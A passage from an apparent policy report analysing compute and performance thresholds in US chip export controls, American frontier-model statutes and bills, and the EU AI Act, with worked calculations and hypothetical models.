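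Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions for requiring a licence. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. A more powerful chip, the H800, followed. Export Compliance Daily says Nvidia developed both chips to comply with the controls, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

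### The rewrite of October 2023

A year after the first rule, the Bureau concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped interconnect speed from the test. It kept the processing limit, now called "total processing performance" (TPP), and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

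Either condition was enough, and the A800 met both. Its TPP was still 4,992, and it had 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density was 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing each restricted chip with several smaller ones. A flat TPP limit of 1,600 would have done that too, but CSET points out that it would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Density separates newer, more efficient chips from older ones. In its announcement, the Bureau said the density threshold was "designed to preempt future workarounds".

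The density test also allows at least one workaround. A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.67, so it needs a full licence. If the maker spreads the design over 700 square millimetres, the density falls to 5.71, and the exporter can use an expedited procedure with 25 days' notice. Larger chips cost more to make, but the extra area could hold cache, a small, fast on-chip memory that counts towards the area and may well improve the product.

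The lighter treatment of gaming cards depends on whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. This part of the test is closer to a standard, because lawyers have to weigh a chip's features and how its maker advertises it.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. The expedited procedure began at 2,400 for a chip of its density, so the H20 needed no licence of either kind. The table compares it with three other Nvidia chips, including the H200, a later and much faster model.

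| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |

### What the rules measured in 2026

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, and that summer it agreed to grant some licences. A broader rule from January 2025 would have capped the total TPP that many countries could buy, but the Commerce Department abandoned it in May.

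The next large change favoured exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* took effect in January 2026. The fastest chips still need a licence for China, but the Bureau now reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS.

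The H200 falls well within these limits. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts a rival chip, AMD's MI325X, at a TPP of 20,800. The limit of 21,000 is therefore one per cent above a product already on sale, much as 28,000 MTOPS was just above the eight-processor machine.

Other conditions address weaknesses in the earlier rules. In 2022 the Bureau took a chip's speed from its maker's manual or brochure, but now an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which should expose another chip like the A800. A limit on each chip does not restrict how many a buyer can link together, so exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. IAPS argues that even this amount would dramatically improve China's capabilities.

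Applicants must also certify that their exports will not delay American orders. In October 2025 the Senate included a stronger measure, the GAIN AI Act, in its version of the annual defence bill. It would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips, but Congress left it out of the final act that December.

The effect of a "case by case" standard depends on the officials who apply it. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

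In August China approved the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. China was licensing imports case by case, and most of each company's American allowance of up to about 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Records that a House committee released in November show American licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). The American threshold was therefore probably not the main limit on supply by mid-2026.

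### Drift, gaming and the case for a number

The supercomputer limit failed mainly because fast computing became widely available, and it would have become obsolete even if every buyer had been honest. Processors became faster for everyone, and scientists linked cheap machines to get more speed. Some users also evaded the limit; a House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were clustering less powerful computers.

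The interconnect limit failed because Nvidia designed around it within weeks, when technology had hardly changed. Nvidia lowered one specification and left the chip's processing power unchanged.

Regular review can correct drift, at least if officials still ask what a given speed makes possible. It works less well against gaming, because a manufacturer can start designing around a new limit the day it is published. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule within weeks, and the Bureau then took a year to respond to Nvidia. The 2023 rule was still an improvement, because a seller loses more by cutting processing power than by cutting interconnect speed. The H20 avoided the rule only by having about 85 per cent less processing power than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. But the H20 kept its fast memory, which helps in running a finished model, and the 2026 policy measures memory bandwidth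 as well.

A chip limit is also only indirectly related to the harm it is meant to prevent. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes thresholds for training compute as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. The speed of a single chip is one step further removed from risk.

Supporters of MTOPS knew it was flawed. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, they argued that it gave everyone a common classification, that officials could raise the threshold as technology advanced, and that "an imperfect benchmark is better than no benchmark". It probably caused some delay, too. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. By the end, the cost to trade was small. In the 2004 financial year, licence applications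 for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to $35 million, while American computer exports to the country came to $780 million.

Licensing also gives the government information. The government issued 395 computer export licences in one year before the 1996 relaxation, according to GAO's 1998 report, and officials learned from each application who wanted a machine and what for. The expedited procedure of 2023 gives them the same information about chips just below the main limit.

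The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory warned in 2000 that controlling single machines while ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". To defend a limit that can be evaded, somebody has to estimate how much delay it causes and what that delay is worth. GAO found that the government had never assessed what particular countries could do with faster computers, so nobody could say whether the MTOPS limit was worth keeping.

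## "Frontier model" in American statutes and bills

American laws on frontier models count the operations a developer uses to train a model, whereas export controls measure how fast a chip or machine can compute. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and all three set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed would need about 10,000 years to perform that many.

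### A placeholder that outlived its order

The number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", a term it defined twice. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes both versions. One covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and escaping human control through deception. A company would have had to assess its model's dangerous abilities to know whether this definition covered it.

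The other definition was a numerical threshold, meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote something more detailed. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then California's legislature had borrowed the 10²⁶ figure.

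It first did so in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or if its developer used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to cover later models that were as capable but needed less compute. The Assembly replaced it with a cost floor, so that a model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* points out that this reversed the second test's effect, since the cost floor narrowed the bill's coverage and would eventually have excluded models that had become cheap to train.

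A rough calculation shows that the cost floor made no difference in 2024. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the rent falls below $1.44, the same training costs less than $100 million and the law no longer covers the model, even though it is just as capable.

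Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", the phrase the Livermore laboratory had used about supercomputer controls.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies even more heavily on size. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, drop the cost of training and move money into the definition of the developer:

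- **A frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must have learned from broad data, be designed for general output and be adaptable to many different tasks.
- **A frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report serious safety incidents.
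- **A large frontier developer** had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition, based on both computing power and spending, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. A frontier model needed more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The act also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

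Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced the old test for large developers with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They also removed the distillation clause. The definitions now match California's with two additions, which Gluck sets out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities doing academic research, though few will need the exemption soon because a single model costs $139 million.

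Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and adds a yearly independent audit for large developers.

In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the compute threshold but sorts developers by AI spending as well as revenue. It would also stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what that clause is aimed at.

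| Text | Compute test | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10²⁶, or enough to match a 2024 model of that size | None | Replaced by final version |
| SB 1047, final | Over 10²⁶, or at least 3 × 10²⁵ spent fine-tuning a covered model | Training over $100 million, or fine-tuning over $10 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
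| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Large: revenue over $500 million in a year | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, original | Over 10²⁶, or distilled from such a model | Computing over $100 million, or over $5 million if distilled | Amended before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, amended | Over 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027; risk plans and audits from 2028 |
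| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ | Large: over three years, revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | In House committees in September 2026 |

The federal bill's prospects were uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its July 23 referral to two committees as the latest action. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to go through committee in September. Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote. House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, and none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

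### Revenue or spending

Using revenue rather than spending as the test changes which companies have the heavier duties. Each of the hypothetical companies below has trained one model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with one model | $20 billion | $60 billion | $400 million | Large | Not large |
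| Growing start-up | $200 million | $300 million | $2 billion | Not large | Large |
| Laboratory with no products | $0 | $0 | $4 billion | Not large | Not large |
| Established AI company | $10 billion | $18 billion | $30 billion | Large | Very large |

Spending looks like a better proxy than revenue. The bank's revenue comes from mortgages and is unrelated to how dangerous its model is, while the start-up is spending $2 billion to build more capable models. But the federal bill also requires a minimum revenue, so it doesn't cover the start-up. The minimum is presumably meant to protect small companies, though a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to write a risk plan.

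All these laws, and the federal bill, count affiliated companies together, which should prevent a developer from splitting itself in two to stay under a threshold, as a French firm might at 50 employees. California's definition of an affiliate includes companies under direct or indirect control, but the released text of the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, that text does not count a parent company that owns its AI subsidiary directly as an affiliate. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could fix the problem with a one-word change.

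### Counting to 10²⁶

Engineers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which a model learns. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 33 trillion tokens therefore needs

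6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just under the threshold. Another trillion tokens brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶. Three per cent more data would be unlikely to make the model noticeably more dangerous, but it would make it a frontier model.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about three per cent of the American threshold. V3 competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

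The three state laws and the federal bill also count computing for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it does. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model, at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, produces 300 billion tokens of attempts and then learns from all of them. Producing them takes two operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10²³. Learning from them takes six, or 9 × 10²³. The new total is 1.002 × 10²⁶, so the model crosses the threshold. If only the learning counts, the total is 9.99 × 10²⁵ and the model stays below the threshold.

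The more natural reading includes the attempts, because reinforcement learning can't happen without them. But none of the texts makes this clear, and a developer this close to the threshold would have a reason to argue for excluding them. The texts also don't address the computing that a second model uses to write training data. The phrase "original training run" seems to exclude failed runs and small experiments, which can use a good deal of a laboratory's computing power.

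The states list fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but don't define the last term. The federal bill refers to any other "substantial modification" and does define it. Its definition covers significant changes in how a frontier model "is deployed", such as releasing its parameters to the public, even though that involves no training. Because the definition applies only to frontier models, it can't help decide whether a model has become one.

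### Distilled, pruned and merged models

Suppose a company trains a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on five trillion tokens of its frontier model's outputs. By the rule of thumb, this takes 9 × 10²³ operations, less than one per cent of the threshold, though the smaller model may come close to the frontier model on many tasks.

The enacted state laws and the federal bill don't mention distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. The student is probably outside their definitions, because they add up the compute used to train one model and make later changes to it, and the student is a new model. A regulator could still argue that the developer also "used" the teacher's training compute to make the student. If the student is outside the definition, the developer need not publish a report on it, though it still has some duties as a frontier developer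 because of the teacher. If a rival made the same student by collecting outputs from the developer's public service, the rival would not be a frontier developer.

The original RAISE Act was the only one of these texts to deal with distillation expressly, but it would not have covered this student. At the rental price used earlier, 9 × 10²³ operations cost about $1.25 million, well below the $5 million floor. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 is harder to apply because it depended on the performance that could reasonably be expected from a given quantity of compute, which varies with whether the developer is assumed to have a better model to learn from. Biden's description of dangerous abilities could have covered the student directly, but the reporting duty depended on the compute threshold.

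Pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model, has the opposite result because it leaves the model's training history unchanged. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and then pruned to half its size remains a frontier model, even if it has lost much of its ability. Developers can also combine the two methods by pruning a large model and then distilling the original into the pruned version. The teacher's training compute arguably counts toward a student made this way. It does not count toward a student of the same size and ability whose training started from random numbers, so the law could cover the first student but not the second.

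Merging models raises a problem of double counting. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model, then fine-tunes one copy for chemistry and another for programming, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ each. Each copy totals 9.5 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The developer then averages the parameters of the two copies, which takes almost no computing. If the base counts once, the merged model totals 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model. If the merger counts as a new model with its own tiny "training run", it falls far below the threshold. The first approach fits the purpose of cumulative counting better, but the texts refer to changes to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular.

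### Models that others have modified

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and change. Suppose one company releases such a model, trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to train it further with reinforcement learning. Together they have used 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations, so the result seems to be a frontier model.

The model may not have a frontier developer, though. In California, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The first company used less than that, and the second used only a fiftieth of the threshold. The Illinois law and the federal bill leave out the words that tie the computing power to the person, so a regulator applying either one has a better argument that the second company is responsible for the combined total.

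California's wording makes sense because it would be harsh to treat a start-up as a frontier developer for downloading a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tuning it for a few thousand dollars. The final version of SB 1047 addressed this more directly, by providing that fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That rule spared small companies, but it applied only when the starting model was already covered, so it too would have missed the two companies that crossed the threshold together.

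The state laws also leave an avoidable gap by setting no lower threshold for biological models. A model trained only on DNA might not even count as a foundation model, which must be designed for "generality of output". Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. That works out at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, 22 times Biden's separate threshold for biological data. The researchers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data to reduce the risk of misuse, but a less careful group could train a similar model on dangerous viruses without becoming a frontier developer.

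### Ability that comes from computation at the time of use

A developer can also make a model perform better after training by letting it reason for longer, try many answers and choose the best, or divide a problem among many copies of itself. None of the American texts counts the computation these methods use.

Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 500-billion-parameter model needs 10¹² operations per token. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10¹⁵ operations. If many copies of the model together write ten billion tokens on one hard problem, they use 10²² operations, ten million times as many, and may solve problems that the short answer could not. A popular service that generates a trillion tokens a day would use 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days, as many as training a frontier model takes, but the model's legal status would not change.

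If the developer later trains the model on those answers, some of the computation that produced them may then count as reinforcement learning. The law would then cover the model because of that training, even though the model could already do the work.

Counting all computation at the time of use would be a poor remedy, because the total depends on how many customers a service has, and a mediocre chatbot with a large audience would qualify. It might be better to test the model with the largest computing budget that its developer allows, but the drafters were trying to avoid capability tests. The FRONTIER Act's spending test includes development, training, security and evaluation, but not the cost of running a finished model for customers, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

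### Drift in both directions

As chips improve, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold will gradually cover models no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, with more crossing it each year than the year before.

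Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10²⁵, two years later. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of five to fourteen months, but even at fourteen months the ability would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The compute needed for other abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, may fall at a different rate.

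A fixed compute threshold can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, covering an inefficient model that took a great deal of compute to train while missing a more capable one that took less. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, because OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning than from a larger model.

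The revenue and spending tests limit the damage from over-inclusion, since the heaviest duties apply only to rich companies. Nothing similar deals with under-inclusion, and the federal bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Legislators know about the problem, and a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may in future pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

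A relative threshold would fit the word "frontier" better. Kumar and Manning also considered a definition that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret. And the law would stop covering a model when somebody trained a much larger one, although the older model would be no safer than before.

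### Why lawmakers keep the number

One legislature after another has copied the same number despite its many gaps, mainly because the alternatives are harder to apply. *Legal Considerations* argues that training compute is easy to quantify and verify, and that developers can estimate it before training begins. A company that has chosen the size of its model and dataset can work out its legal position with one multiplication. It can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test, and the result depends on who designs the test and how hard they try to bring out those abilities.

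Compute on this scale is also difficult to hide. At the speed assumed earlier, training with 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days takes about 29,000 chips, the electricity to run them and usually a contract with a data centre. An inspector who distrusted a developer's figure could compare it with records of the chips, electricity and contracts. According to the same paper, training compute is harder to manipulate than other technical measures, and more closely related to performance than the number of parameters or the amount of data.

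These are good reasons for using compute to decide who must answer questions about their models, but weaker reasons for treating everyone below the threshold as safe. Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and counting it accurately doesn't make it a better measure of risk. Distillation and longer reasoning weaken the link between training compute and capability without making the operations any harder to count.

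A developer just above the threshold could also avoid it easily by stopping training a trillion tokens early. A small company would gain little beyond avoiding some reports, but a large one whose only model was near the threshold would avoid having to publish a risk plan and, in Illinois, undergo an annual audit. A developer that already has a model above the threshold would remain a frontier developer even if it kept the next one below it.

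Outsiders would find such behaviour hard to detect. Economists could see the French firms gathered at 49 employees because they had records for every firm. Leading AI developers seldom publish their training compute, so most figures are outside estimates, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot distinguish a model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ from one at 1.02 × 10²⁶. Regulators could detect the behaviour by requiring developers to report any training run above, say, half the threshold.

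## "Systemic risk" models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also counts training operations, but it only presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The developer can try to prove otherwise, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models that fall below the threshold.

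The Act requires providers, the companies that put such models on the EU market, to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers that break these rules face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### From "general-purpose" to "systemic"

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

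Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

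Because the third definition depends on the second, a serious danger can fall outside it. If a model two years behind the leaders could still help a novice grow a dangerous bacterium, Article 3(65), read literally, would not treat that as a systemic risk, because the ability would no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

Under Article 51, a model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10²⁵ figure applies to the first condition, as a substitute for tests that hardly existed when the Act was written. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the figure as an initial threshold.

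### Who has to prove what

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can be due before there is a model to test.

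The provider may argue in its notification that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. It can cite benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, but not safeguards, which the Commission regards as ways to manage a systemic risk that still exists. In practice, a provider will usually have to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models.

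Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify classifying a model as a systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute, and a small but capable model will usually score low on all three. Later criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and numbers of users. The Commission notes in an FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there.

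| Situation | Who must prove it | What they must show | When the extra duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above 10²⁵ | Provider | Its compute estimate and how it made it | From the moment the model meets the threshold |
| Provider contests the presumption | Provider | That the model presents no systemic risk | Until the Commission accepts the argument |
| Model below 10²⁵ | Commission | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | From the day the provider learns of the designation |
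| Provider contests a designation | Provider | Objective, detailed and new reasons, at least six months later | Until the Commission lifts the designation |

### What the guidelines added

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't bind companies or the EU's Court of Justice, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. They add a second, lower compute threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, which comes before the question of systemic risk. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

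The threshold of 10²³ operations is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech meets both the compute and language conditions, but the Commission does not consider it general-purpose if it can do nothing else. It also excludes models that only compose songs, even if they can sing words. A chess program is also too narrow, and it fails the language condition. An unusually versatile model, however, can qualify with less than 10²³ operations.

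Excluding narrow models could leave dangerous ones uncovered. Evo 2, the DNA model, generates genetic sequences and no language, so it probably isn't general-purpose. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a more dangerous model of the same kind would probably fall outside this part of the Act too.

The guidelines also answer several questions about counting compute that the American laws leave open. Providers should generally count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. If they merge models, they must include the compute used to train the merged weights. Unlike the American chip rules, the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

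Providers must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they discard. They can leave out the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data and the original training of a teacher model used in distillation.

These rules make a large difference to the distilled student from the American example, which took 9 × 10²³ operations to train on five trillion tokens. If its teacher had 500 billion parameters, writing those tokens took

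2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁴ operations,

and the European total is 5.9 × 10²⁴, well over half the threshold. If the developer generated two answers for each one it kept, the total rises to 1.09 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. A developer that reuses data it has already made public avoids this part of the count, though the student learns exactly as much.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. That tolerance is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but it makes it harder to tell which models near the threshold exceed it, and their developers would have the most reason to choose a low estimate.

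### One model or several

Developers release new versions of their models constantly, and counting training compute afresh for each version would make the threshold easy to avoid. The guidelines treat everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

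The draft guidelines set a much stricter threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the final version raised the threshold to 10²⁴, more than three hundred times as high, without any change to the Act.

### Three invented models

A telecoms company plans to train Alder, a model with 400 billion parameters, on five trillion tokens of repetitive, badly cleaned text. The training will take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the Commission at the planning stage, and it attaches forecasts that Alder will perform like models from two years earlier. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so it helps the company's case that Alder is only 20 per cent above it. While the Commission decides, the company has the same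 duties as a leading laboratory.

If the Commission accepts the forecasts, those duties end on the day it tells the company. But the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example because a later round of reinforcement learning makes Alder much better than expected. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

A start-up with excellent data built Birch, a model with 100 billion parameters. Its training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and it finds flaws in software as well as the best models do. Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities counts as a systemic-risk model whatever its compute, and Article 52 appears to require the start-up to notify the Commission. But until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, its guidelines interpret this duty as applying only when a model crosses the compute threshold or results from a large modification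 of an existing systemic-risk model.

If the Commission's reading is right, the start-up therefore doesn't have to tell it about Birch, and the Commission has to find out how good the model is and designate it. If the start-up has published the weights by then, designation won't recall the copies people already have. Still, a developer gains less by stopping just short of 10²⁵ than by stopping short of the American threshold, because the Commission can designate a strong model below 10²⁵ if it notices it.

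A third developer releases Cedar, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for anyone to download. A hospital supplier fine-tunes it on medical notes using 2 × 10²³ operations, less than one per cent of the original amount, and doesn't become a provider. A security firm trains Cedar further with reinforcement learning, using 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40 per cent of the original amount. The firm becomes the provider of a new model that the Commission presumes to have high-impact capabilities, so it must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself.

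If the security firm had spent only 5 × 10²⁴, a sixth of the original training compute, it would not become a provider. But if it didn't know Cedar's training compute and couldn't estimate it, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the firm would become a provider. The same modification has different legal results depending on what Cedar's developer has disclosed.

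Someone can also use a tiny fraction of the original compute to remove the refusals that a developer trained into an open model. This may well change the systemic risk significantly, which is the test behind the one-third threshold, so the Commission could treat that person as a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* makes this harder to argue, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they exceed one third of the original compute, without calling the figure indicative.

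The Act has the same gap as the American laws when two companies train a model in turn. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is above 10²⁵. Neither has to notify based on compute alone, because the first company stayed below 10²⁵ and the second used less than a third of the original compute.

### The moving benchmark

The EU identifies models with systemic risk by comparing them with "the most advanced" models. If the law listed fixed abilities instead, such as writing working software, it would soon cover almost every new model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes systemic-risk models as the most advanced "at that point in time". The guidelines confirm that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capabilities.

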